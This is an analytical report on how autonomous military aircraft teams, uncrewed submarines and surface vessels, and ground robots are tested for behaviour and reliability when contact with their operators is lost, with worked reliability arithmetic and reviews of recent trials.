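Still, CODE tested the problem more directly than most of its successors did. Over three weeks, its testers cut off communications and navigation together and made the aircraft deal with unplanned targets. The trials are reasonable evidence that a team can continue a mission without its commander, though they reveal little about how reliably it can do so.

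DARPA arranged to hand the software to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the US Navy organisation that develops and buys aircraft. NAVAIR had built a laboratory and a library of the tested algorithms, and offered both to the other services. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. In its account of the handover, DARPA named no operational aircraft that was due to receive the software.

### Combat drones that fly with fighters

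This kind of teamwork is most likely to enter service with the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it has ordered two types, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all.

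The Air Force buys the mission software separately. Six companies may supply it, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, have funding to compete for the main role. All must use the same interfaces so that a program can move from one aircraft to another.

The flights have become more ambitious during 2026:

- In February, Shield AI's program Hivemind flew a prototype FQ-44 over the Mojave Desert and completed every test point needed to show that it worked with the aircraft, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). General Atomics' prototype flew for four hours under Collins's software, as Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* reports.
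- By September, the FQ-42 was flying with crewed fighters, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described real teaming trials as still ahead.
- In October, a fighter pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit of an F-22 for the first time, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.
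- On 26 October, two FQ-44s flew in formation in Nevada under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first flight of its kind for these aircraft.

The October formation flight is the closest of these to a team trial, but the commander was apparently in contact throughout. An automatic summary attached to the Greek report *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) says that an operator on the ground gave the pair general instructions, and it lists limited communications and electronic warfare among the conditions for future tests. Shield AI claimed the flight was a success, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026).

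Singsit (2026), in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*, reports a flight of another Air Force aircraft in Nevada by the Air Force Research Laboratory and an experimental unit of Air Combat Command. Involving an operational command should help, because its crews may ask to test situations that engineers hadn't considered. But teaming is a broad term, and a drone can practise it with every link working, so the flight may not have tested a loss of contact.

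### One program on many aircraft

Commercial software can now move quickly between aircraft. When Shield AI's Hivemind flew a pair of MQM-178 Firejets, small jets normally used as targets, they were the sixth type of aircraft it had flown, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI Touts Collaborative Flights Of Two AI Piloted Unmanned Jets*. It has since flown others. Moving a program to a new aircraft shows that the interfaces work, but not that the lost-link behaviour carries over, since turn radius, fuel, antennas and timeouts may all differ.

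In December 2025, the US Navy flew two BQM-177As, fast target drones, off California using Hivemind autonomy software. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes the flight as beyond the remote operator's visual range. It does not mention cutting the link, and an operator who can't see an aircraft may still have a working link to it.

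The electronic warfare flight that L3Harris and Shield AI announced in July 2026 comes closer to the conditions of a jammed battlefield. It used L3Harris's Green Wolf drone and followed a simulated trial in February. The lead drones detected and analysed unknown radio threats and shared the data through an L3Harris network. Hivemind then rerouted the drones behind them through a safer area. L3Harris (2026) says all this happened without human input.

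However, the rerouting depended on a working network, because the leading drones found the threat and the drones behind them needed that information to avoid it. If a jammer had cut the drones off from one another, the followers might have flown into the danger. People did not need to intervene during the flight, but L3Harris does not mention whether they could have, or whether the team ever lost a link.

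| Trial | Live aircraft | Did testers cut the commander's link? | Length of outage | Who announced the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 | Yes, and GPS | "Extended periods" | DARPA |
| CODE, February 2019 | 6 | Yes, and GPS | Not given | DARPA |
| Navy target drones, December 2025 | 2 | No cut reported | None reported | NAVAIR |
| Green Wolf, July 2026 | Several | No cut reported | None reported | L3Harris and Shield AI |
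| FQ-44 pair, October 2026 | 2 | Apparently not | None reported | Shield AI |

DARPA, NAVAIR and L3Harris each announced results of work they had paid for or carried out, and none named an outside evaluator.

In June 2026, Leonardo of Italy and Baykar of Turkey completed the first live flights of K-SWARM, a project to coordinate crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Singsit (2026), in *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye*. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales is flying SwarmMaster, which lets several drones work together under one operator. In August, Shield AI (2026) and Taiwan's state weapons institute announced that three Mighty Hornet III drones had completed a coordinated search. Taiwanese engineers had adapted the software in less than three months. Boeing's MQ-28 took part in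 Valiant Shield 2026, a large Pacific exercise, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valient Shield 2026 by Boeing*.

These trials are evidence of cooperation, but there seems to be no public figure for how long any of the teams flew without its operator, and no published independent assessment. A flight in Norway came closer to testing lost contact. Hivemind flew an Airbus DT25 that tracked another aircraft in what Defense Daily calls "permissive and degraded environments". "Degraded" could mean a jammed control link, lost GPS or something else, and the DT25 was a single drone, so the flight could not test a split team.

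### Demonstrations and tests

Critics can fairly call most of these flights staged successes. The developer usually helps to choose the scenario and the day, knows what will go wrong and when, and decides what to announce. A drone team that copes with a broken link only one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a film of that success would look the same as a film of a reliable team.

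Developers can reasonably reply that an early flight is meant to find out whether the software can control the aircraft at all, and that cutting links before that works would teach them little. NAVAIR argues that cheap stand-in aircraft make testing faster and let engineers improve the software in small steps. Shield AI's February flight had definite test points that it could have failed. Realistic ranges are also scarce. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms lack access to places where they could refine their products under field conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, wants to change that.

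Armed forces also have a reason to keep their results secret. An enemy who knew how long a team waits before reassigning a silent member's targets could time its jamming to cause duplicate attacks. They may therefore have better results than they publish.

This defence is convincing for first flights but weaker for aircraft that the Air Force has already ordered in quantity. By then, the buyer needs to know how often the team fails, and secrecy is no reason to keep the results from its own testers. The Air Force has given itself some leverage. It will choose a main software supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its crews' needs, but its announcement doesn't specify a lost-link test.

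A proper test would need someone other than the developer to choose when the links fail and which drones lose contact. Six drones can split into two groups in 31 ways, and ten drones in 511. With the outage lengths and mission phases from a single-drone test matrix added, there are far too many combinations to fly. Simulation with the real software could cover them all, and live flights could then repeat the worst cases. Testers should leave the silent drones working in some runs and remove them for good in others, because a team that handles one case well may fail the other.

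The score should count duplicate visits, uncovered targets and the time the drones take to agree again after they reunite. Testers should also compare the team with drones that follow separate lists of targets, drawn up by a planner before take-off. In the example on the road, such lists would have sent each drone to the right place in half the time, without any messages. The lists would fail if a drone crashed or a new target appeared, so a cooperating team has to do better in those cases. DARPA could have made this comparison in CODE, because existing drones already went back to their last programmed mission, but it published no figures comparing the two.

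## Validating vessels and submarines that run for weeks unsupervised

An aircraft that loses contact usually lands, crashes or reconnects within hours, but a vessel may have weeks of its mission left and be hundreds of miles from port. Submarines are normally out of contact while underwater, so operators schedule times for them to communicate, and a missed appointment is the first sign of trouble. Surface vessels can use radio, but they sail among ships whose crews expect them to obey the international collision rules. Neither type has anyone on board to change a clogged filter or restart a generator.

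### Scheduled contact under water

To test how a submarine responds to lost contact, testers have to interfere with the surfacing window, the period when it comes up and raises an antenna. Switching off a transmitter during a dive does not test this, because the submarine is not due to receive a message then.

Suppose a submarine travels at 3 knots and surfaces for half an hour each day to report its condition, collect new orders and correct its position by satellite. Its operators treat it as missing if it hasn't reported by a set deadline. The longer they wait, the larger the area they may have to search. A day after its last report, the submarine could be anywhere within 72 nautical miles, a circle of about 16,300 square nautical miles. After two days the circle is four times as large. The planned route narrows the search only if the submarine is still following it.

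Reacting to every missed report would cause frequent false alarms. If rough water or a ship overhead randomly blocks 5% of daily reports, a 30-day mission has a 79% chance of at least one miss. The chance of two misses in a row is about 7%, and of three in a row about 0.3%. Waiting for three misses in a row would therefore prevent most false alarms from random misses, but a three-day storm could still trigger one on a healthy submarine.

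The operators and the submarine can also count missed contacts differently. If the submarine's report arrives but the acknowledgement is lost, the operators record a successful contact and the submarine records a failure. After enough failures, the submarine may leave for an emergency meeting point where nobody expects it. Testers should block reports in some contact windows and only the acknowledgements in others, then compare the two counts.

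When the submarine misses a window, it also misses a position fix. If its position estimate drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it will be off by nearly 11 nautical miles after 30 days without a fix, far enough to miss a recovery ship. A test that blocks the radio but leaves satellite navigation working would not reveal this error.

The table lists the usual choices when contact fails, for submarines and surface vessels.

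| Action | Vessel | When it helps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next window | Submarine | Bad weather or a ship overhead | Operators still don't know its condition |
| Go to a meeting point | Either | A broken long-range radio | Navigation error, or nobody there |
| Drop ballast and surface | Submarine | Loss of power or a small leak | Collision or capture |
| Scuttle | Either | Likely capture by an enemy | A false alarm destroys a working vessel |
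| Loiter | Surface vessel | A short outage in open water | Confuses nearby ships |
| Stop and drift | Surface vessel | A fault in the steering or autonomy | Grounding or collision |

A submarine should be able to drop ballast even when most of its other systems have failed. A designer can hold the weight with an electromagnet so that it falls when the power fails, although a brief dip in power may then end a mission that was going well. The weight also has to be heavy enough to offset flooding. Releasing 100 kg of steel in seawater gives about 87 kg of lift, which cancels a leak of only about 85 litres. A test in a calm tank with a dry hull would show that the weight falls, but not that a leaking submarine would rise. A submarine resting on the seabed may also have to break free of mud.

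Scuttling has the opposite purpose, which is to keep the vessel out of enemy hands. It can't be reversed, so the rule that triggers it needs stronger evidence than a missed report, such as an engine failure near a hostile coast. Testers can replace the flooding valve with a dummy and record when the software would have opened it. They should also test the rule on many harmless outages, because in peacetime sinking a healthy submarine is probably a worse mistake than failing to sink one that could be captured.

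### Losing contact on the surface

A surface vessel can normally use a satellite link, so losing the link is unexpected, as it is for an aircraft. But a vessel can't land. The nearest equivalent is to stop, and a stopped vessel drifts. If it stops 12 nautical miles offshore and drifts towards land at one knot, it could run aground within 12 hours. Loitering under power prevents drifting, but other crews find a circling vessel hard to predict. Planners therefore need holding areas away from shipping lanes, with one within reach of every part of the route.

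According to TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*, the US Navy's 2026 requirements call for medium-sized uncrewed vessels to operate autonomously by day and night, obey the collision rules, and keep out of some zones and stay inside others. They must also stop all radio emissions on command and continue operating with passive sensors.

That last requirement amounts to deliberately cutting the return link. The vessel may still receive orders, but it can't acknowledge them, and its operators can't tell whether a silent vessel has sunk. They need a missed-report deadline, as a submarine's operators do.

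The Navy lists two other features as desirable but not mandatory: the ability to carry out five days of planned manoeuvres without communications, and an emergency stop that lets an operator shut down the engines and leave the vessel drifting. A vessel could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without showing that it can run alone for five days. Because the emergency stop is operated remotely, it needs a working command link.

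### The arithmetic of thirty days

A mission-ending failure is one that stops a vessel from finishing its task, such as the loss of all propulsion. Suppose a navy wants a 90% chance of completing 30 days, or 720 hours, without one. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through is

*R* = e^(−720/*M*)

where *M* is the mean number of hours between such failures. Setting *R* to 0.9 gives

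*M* = 720 ÷ 0.1054 ≈ 6,830 hours

That is more than nine months of continuous running. The mean has to be so much longer than the mission because many failures come well before the mean. A vessel with a mean of 720 hours, or 30 days, would finish only 37% of its 30-day missions.

Showing that a vessel meets the target takes longer still. A vessel with exactly a 90% chance of completing each mission would complete *n* in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 10% at 22 missions. A team that sees 22 missions without a failure, a total of 660 days at sea, can therefore be 90% confident that the vessel meets the target. If one mission fails, the team needs 38 missions in total, with no second failure.

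| Mission length | Mean time between failures needed | Failure-free time needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,140 hours | 110 days |
| 30 days | 6,830 hours | 660 days |
| 90 days | 20,500 hours | 5.4 years |
| 1 year | 83,100 hours | 22 years |

Ten identical vessels could share the 22 missions and complete them in three rounds, or about 90 days at sea, but only if engineers don't change the design or software in the meantime. The team also can't replace 22 long missions with 660 one-day trips, because corrosion, fouling and clogged filters build up over a voyage. This wear makes the last week of a mission riskier than the first, so the constant failure rate in the formula is too simple.

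### What a 720-hour engine test adds

In 2021, Congress made endurance testing a condition for the Navy's large uncrewed vessels. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced that four engine configurations had each run for 720 continuous hours with no human intervention or maintenance. Caterpillar supplied two, Cummins one and MTU one. An engine failed the test if it developed any problem that would have needed maintenance during 30 days on an uncrewed ship.

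These rules are strict, and a run like this should expose an engine that needs frequent attention. But each configuration was different, so the results can't be pooled. One successful run gives 90% confidence only that the success rate is above 10%. An engine that averages 1,000 hours between failures, far below the 6,830 needed, would pass about half the time.

In December 2025, Congress repealed the 2021 provision and set a new requirement, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). New contracts for medium and large vessels must include a 720-hour demonstration without maintenance, and the Navy must certify that the demonstration succeeded before accepting a vessel. The test may take place on land or at sea. It must cover "any of" two systems, the main propulsion or the electrical supply, which seems to allow a company to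 test just one. The provision doesn't cover steering, sensors or the autonomy software, although a failure in any of them could end a mission.

A rig on land lets engineers run an engine around the clock and measure it in detail. One of the four tests took place inland, in San Antonio, Texas. A rig doesn't reproduce the ship's rolling, salt air or fuel stirred up in a half-empty tank unless engineers add them. Engineers also usually test the engine without the software that will control it at sea.

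Companies can also use failure records from engines already in service. These cover far more hours than any trial, but crews maintained most of those engines. Suppose the records show that an engine stopped once every 10,000 hours on average, and that for each stoppage the crew fixed nine smaller faults that would otherwise have stopped the engine. Without the crew, the engine would stop once every 1,000 hours on average, and its chance of running for 30 days without stopping would fall from 93% to 49%.

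Spare equipment helps less when the same fault can disable both the original and the spare. If a vessel needs only one of its two engines, and each has an independent 80% chance of lasting the mission, the chance that at least one lasts is 96%. A 5% chance of dirty fuel that stops both engines reduces this to 91%. Testers can't identify that shared fault from records for individual engines.

A quicker method is to cause faults on purpose and count how often the vessel recovers. If it recovers by itself from 95% of faults, it can have a fault every 340 hours, about once a fortnight, and still meet the 30-day target. Forty-five successful recoveries in a row would give 90% confidence that the recovery rate is at least 95%, and a team could trigger 45 faults in a few weeks. The team would still need enough time at sea to measure how often faults occur, and it can trigger only the faults it has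 thought of. Even so, this seems the best use of limited sea time, because it tests whether the vessel can handle faults without a crew.

Testers should cut the command link during these trials. Otherwise someone ashore may restart a generator that the vessel could not have restarted alone.

### What the surface vessels have done

Sea Hunter, a prototype built under DARPA, has been sailing since 2016, and the Navy acquired its sister vessel Seahawk in 2021. In 2026 Sea Hunter took part in RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, and travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. Seapower (2026) carried the announcement from Leidos, which developed the vessel. The voyage is good evidence that Sea Hunter can cross an ocean, but at 10 knots it would take just over eight days, about a quarter of a 30-day mission.

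Leidos also named Seahawk as the first medium uncrewed vessel to deploy operationally with an aircraft carrier's strike group. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the USS Theodore Roosevelt's group deployed with such a vessel on 8 October, but the Navy would not tell Vincent which model it was. Crewed warships nearby can watch the vessel and perhaps send someone across to repair it, so time spent with the group is weaker evidence that the vessel can last on its own, unless the Navy records every such visit.

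In a separate programme, Ghost Fleet Overlord, a Pentagon office developed larger test vessels, including Ranger and Nomad. Ranger launched an SM-6 missile from a containerized launcher in 2021. In 2024 it was the receiving ship in a refuelling trial in which nobody on board handled the hose. These are useful demonstrations of single tasks. But Ranger can also carry a crew, and hours with people on board count towards unattended endurance only if those people don't touch anything.

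DARPA designed Defiant, the 180-foot vessel of its No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, with no provision for people. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* reports that in September 2025 Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to southern California in five days, averaging about 9 knots. It spent a week at Port Hueneme, where it docked itself several times and took on water through a refuelling hose with nobody aboard. It then covered another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month.

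Engineers modified it over the winter to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. By late March it was in final acceptance trials for its navigation, perception and machinery-control software.

DARPA wants a vessel that can operate for up to a year without human intervention, but Defiant's first ocean passage lasted 120 hours. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* quotes an engineer at Serco, the builder, who gave the aim as 90% reliability at sea for a year. If that means a 90% chance of avoiding a mission-ending failure, the vessel must average about 83,000 hours between such failures.

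Fuel also limits how long Defiant can operate. According to Naval Technology, the vessel has a range of 7,000 nautical miles, or about 32 days at the average speed of that first passage. A longer voyage at that speed would require refuelling at sea, so a failed hose connection could end it, just as an engine failure could.

The power system is still changing, too. In May 2026 Hyliion received a contract to test a new type of generator on Defiant. *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a press release from Arc Boats that Seapower published in November, announced that Arc would supply the vessel's power management and electrical systems. Arc says its system will resolve faults without people and let operators start high-voltage equipment remotely, which once required a technician. Arc puts the vessel's time at sea at up to 90 days, not a year. These changes may well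 make Defiant more reliable, but its hours with the old equipment will be weaker evidence of its reliability.

The Navy has moved from prototypes to buying vessels in quantity. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in April that private investment and years of testing with Overlord and Sea Hunter had made further government-funded prototypes unnecessary. The U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies in May for tests at sea between June and October. Each company that passed would receive $15 million and become eligible for production contracts. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Navy announced plans in September to order 30 vessels, ten from each of three companies.

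One vessel could complete four 30-day missions between June and September. Four missions without a failure would show, with 90% confidence, only that the success rate is above 56%. Covering the mandatory range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots takes only 100 hours.

The Navy argues that urgent needs can't wait for traditional prototyping. Rebecca Gassler, who was then in charge of buying its robotic systems, told TWZ that some companies would test their autonomy on stand-in boats. Finished vessels would then have to repeat the full endurance test and have their autonomy completely retested with the production controls. Ordering early is defensible on those terms, since ten vessels of one design could supply the missing evidence in a few months. It would be much less defensible if the Navy sent all ten on operations before anyone had counted their failures.

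### Orca and Ghost Shark

There is less public evidence on the large submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) lists Boeing's Orca as the Navy's Extra-Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle. Boeing says the Orca can cross open ocean, follow the bottom and stay moored on the seabed for long periods.

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Navy identified continuing technical problems in 2024 with Orca's autonomy, battery endurance and navigation (Breaking Defense, 2025). A submarine out of contact depends on all three. The Navy planned to begin operational testing in 2025 while it was still accepting the five prototypes from Boeing, so a fault found in one submarine may already exist in others it has accepted.

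GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) partly blames how the Navy ran the programme. Auditors visited naval centres and squadrons and interviewed more than 200 officials between January 2023 and March 2025. They found that the Navy had committed early to fixed requirements for Orca and its large surface vessel, which contributed to long development times and less relevant results. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) had already called for a better approach. The 2026 audit favours building and testing in short cycles, which suits software but complicates endurance testing, because each redesign can make earlier hours at sea less relevant.

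Australia's Ghost Shark is closer to service. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, reported in November that the Australian Navy was fielding payloads on these submarines. They will carry aerial drones and sea mines, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* (2026). Officials told CNA that Ghost Shark can travel long distances and would work alongside crewed submarines. That description is too vague to test. A useful figure would be the number of hours between mission-ending failures, or the share of surfacing windows in which the submarine made contact. A missed window is more serious when the submarine carries mines, because it may lay them in the wrong place if it hasn't received a change of orders.

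### Two drone boat accidents in 2025

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 involved much smaller vessels. Most public information about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, which published its account on 20 August.

In the earlier incident, four people told Reuters, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel built by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but he survived and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) dates this to 23 June and says a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

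In July, a boat stalled during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters obtained videos, which two of its sources verified, and matched the shape and markings of one boat to BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair, based on its appearance.

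The video is strong evidence that the collision happened, but the evidence about causes is much weaker. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Two others said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels.

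Officials did not confirm any of this to Reuters. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, and the Defense Innovation Unit declined to comment on the contract. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes or the contract, though a spokesperson described its drone testing as "competitive and iterative". L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

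Neither accident has been shown to result from a lost link. "Breakdowns in communication" could mean that two programs on the same boat exchanged bad data while the link to the operator worked. A stale command could in principle start the engine of a boat under tow, but nothing in either account indicates that this happened.

The accidents still suggest two cheap tests. Engineers can send a start command to a boat in towing mode and check that the boat rejects it. They can also place a stationary dummy boat in the path of a moving one, then cut the moving boat's link to its operator and see whether it avoids the dummy. A team that tests only with moving targets could miss a failure to avoid stationary ones.

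Vincent reports that the Navy later used a Corsair, in the summer of 2026, to rescue the two-man crew of a helicopter that had come down in the Strait of Hormuz. One rescue is weak evidence of how often the boat stalls, but it shows why commanders may not want to wait for perfect reliability.

### Judging seamanship

The international collision rules, known as COLREGs, apply to every vessel on the high seas. When two powered vessels approach head-on, each must turn right. When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its right must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of it. The other vessel should hold its course and speed. It may act once the first vessel is clearly failing to keep clear, and must act when the first vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Different rules apply in fog.

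Much of this depends on judgement. A vessel keeping clear must act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and any vessel may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A tester can't derive a specific distance or time from such phrases.

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 15 knots and a ship on its right is heading west at the same speed. Each is 3 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 12 minutes. The uncrewed vessel must keep clear. The table gives the closest distance between them for four responses, assuming the turn is instant and the ship holds its course.

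| Response | Closest distance | A mariner's likely view |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right 30 degrees at once | 1.1 nautical miles | Correct, passing behind the ship |
| Turn left 30 degrees at once | 1.1 nautical miles | Wrong, passing ahead of the ship |
| Turn right 5 degrees at once | 0.2 nautical miles | Too small for the ship's crew to notice |
| Turn right 30 degrees after 8 minutes | 0.4 nautical miles | Right direction, but late |

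If testers scored distance alone, the first two responses would rate equally, even though one breaks the rule. Testers therefore also need to score the direction, size and timing of each turn. Software can do this for thousands of simulated encounters and reject the clear violations.

In harder cases, testers need human mariners for comparison. They could have 20 experienced officers handle the same encounter in a simulator and record when each one turns. If all the officers turn between eight and 13 minutes before the predicted collision, software that turns only three minutes before the collision is behaving unlike any of them. A panel can then review recordings without knowing which vessel had a human in charge. If the panel splits evenly, the encounter is probably a poor basis for a pass or a fail, and testers should report the disagreement instead of averaging the panel's judgments.

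Comparing the software with people has its own weakness, since human crews also have collisions. Software that turns earlier than any of the 20 officers may be safer, or it may surprise the other ship's crew. To find out which, testers need a person steering the other ship as well, because a scripted ship doesn't react.

Real voyages provide too few encounters to replace simulation. If Defiant had met one ship at close quarters every 100 nautical miles on its two reported passages, it would have had about 21 encounters. Even if it handled all 21 correctly, testers could only conclude, with 90% confidence, that it mishandles fewer than about one in ten encounters. But a simulator may leave out glare, wave clutter on the radar, or an unlit wooden fishing boat. GAO also warns that the Navy has no cohesive plan for investing in the digital tools its operational tests need.

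Testers should run the same encounters with the operator connected and then with the link down. A run-time monitor can keep the vessel out of forbidden areas, but it won't replace an operator who would have noticed a misjudged turn. The Navy's radio-silent mode needs its own runs because a vessel that emits nothing can't use radar, and cameras may not pick up an unlit boat at night or any boat in fog. In some runs with the link down, the other ship's crew should radio the vessel to ask what it intends to do, so that testers can see what the crew does when no operator can answer.

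## Testing ground robots that lose radio contact

A ground robot that loses its link can usually brake and stay exactly where it is, which most aircraft and vessels can't do. Stopping is therefore the usual rule on land. It takes little power and needs no map or satellite fix, and the last position shown on the operator's display stays roughly correct.

The robot still travels some distance first. The ULTRA, a supply vehicle that US soldiers have tried out in Army exercises in Europe, has a top speed of 35 miles an hour, or 15.6 metres a second, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Suppose it treats the link as lost after one second of silence and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

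15.6 × 1 + 15.6² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 56 metres

With a five-second timeout, the distance would be nearly 120 metres. On a slope, the robot also needs a brake that holds without power, which a test on flat ground won't check.

A bigger weakness of stopping is that a robot in a radio shadow stays there. Contact lost to jamming may return when the jamming ends, but if a hill or a bend in a tunnel is blocking the signal, waiting won't restore it, and somebody has to bring a radio closer or fetch the robot.

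### Where a robot should not stop

On a road, a stopped robot blocks the lane, and vehicles behind it have to wait or drive onto a verge that may be mined.

A robot that stops under fire is an easy target. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Four ground robots for one evacuation* that Russian drones and artillery attack the robots that fetch wounded Ukrainian soldiers. If one of these robots stopped when it lost contact, it would leave the casualty in the open. According to The Next Web (2026), Ukraine has also lost some of its Lancers, vehicles from the US company Forterra, particularly when they got stuck in deep mud where Russian forces could target them. A rule that made them stop when they lost contact would expose them in the same way.

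A robot that stops in a tunnel can block the rest of its team. At the 2021 DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search underground, a tracked robot from the Australian team CSIRO Data61 came off its track on a mine rail and got stuck in a narrow tunnel. A moving barrier had closed the passage behind it, and the robot blocked the only other route to a cavern that a second robot was trying to reach. The second robot had to go back through a low cave, where it fitted only after launching the drone it carried on its back.

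Planners can mark the stretches of a route where a robot that loses contact should keep going to the next wide or sheltered place before it stops. The robot has to drive that far by itself, so testers should cut the link at the start of each marked stretch and check that the robot gets off the stretch before stopping.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The contest is the best public experiment on ground robots that lose contact, because rock and bends in the course cut the radio links and the teams had to plan for those losses. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, robots searched a course of tunnels, caves and mock city infrastructure for objects such as backpacks and phones. A team scored a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. The deciding run lasted 60 minutes, with 40 objects to find.

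DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) allowed each team one human supervisor, the only person who could send radio commands to robots on the course. Up to four helpers could prepare the robots at the entrance but could not see any maps or findings. The rules permitted remote driving, although DARPA did not expect it to work over the course's poor radio links. Team members could not enter the course to free a robot. DARPA changed the layout between runs.

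Each robot needed an emergency stop that its team could trigger by radio and a second one that DARPA's staff could trigger with their own transmitter. Robots weighing more than 10 kg also needed a stop button on the body. Only a person could trigger these stops, so teams could let their robots carry on after losing contact.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that CERBERUS, an international team with four-legged robots, and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points. CERBERUS won the tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and two other teams scored 2 each.

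DARPA designed the course and kept it secret, so the competition was a much fairer test than a developer's demonstration. But each team had only one deciding run, and the teams used different kinds of robots, so the scores can't show which rule for handling lost contact was best. The teams' accounts of what went wrong are more useful.

### Going back the way it came

By default, a CERBERUS robot backtracked when it lost contact:

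1. It recorded its path while exchanging heartbeats with the base station.
2. After a set number of missed heartbeats in a row, it dropped its task.
3. It retraced its own path until the base station answered.
4. It sent its findings, and the supervisor could give it a new task.

Backtracking needs no satellite navigation, and it follows a path that was passable a few minutes earlier. If the robot has driven into a radio shadow, backtracking also restores contact, which stopping can't do.

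The supervisor could override the default by giving a robot a time budget for exploring out of contact. In the deciding run, the budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes, and the return could take just as long. In earlier 30-minute practice runs, the team scored 7 points on the first day, when it let a robot explore out of range, and 6 on the second, when it let none do so. The robots covered less new ground on the second day, which the team attributes to the restriction. But a one-point difference between runs on different layouts means little, and the robot that went out of range on the first day caught a foot in a railway track and shut down.

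Backtracking fails if the path back is blocked. In the deciding run, a moving obstacle blocked one CERBERUS robot, which tried for a while to get past and then began to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the backtracking, and the robot had no radio contact there, so it stayed stuck for the rest of the run. The supervisor did not realise that the robot still worked. A second robot got stuck in much the same way but within radio range, so the supervisor was able to cancel its backtracking and send it elsewhere.

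The pair is close to a controlled comparison, and the fault it reveals is easy to fix. Every fallback behaviour should be able to end without a person's help. CSIRO Data61's software, for example, lowered the priority of a passage after a robot failed to get through, so that the robot would prefer any other route. A tester can check for the CERBERUS fault by cutting the link and then closing the passage behind the robot.

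This fault would not have been apparent from the score, because the stuck robot accounted for eight of the team's 23 points even though it was operational for only 31% of its 57 minutes on the course.

### Dropping radios along the way

A robot can also extend the radio link as it moves by dropping small battery-powered relays, usually at corners or junctions. Each relay passes messages to the one before it, back to the base station. The robot has to drop each relay while it still has contact, because a relay out of range of the previous one can't pass messages back.

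A chain of relay radios fails if any one of them fails, unless the radios are close enough together for messages to skip the failed one. If each relay has an independent 95% chance of working, a chain of three that can't skip relays works 86% of the time, and a chain of eight works 66% of the time.

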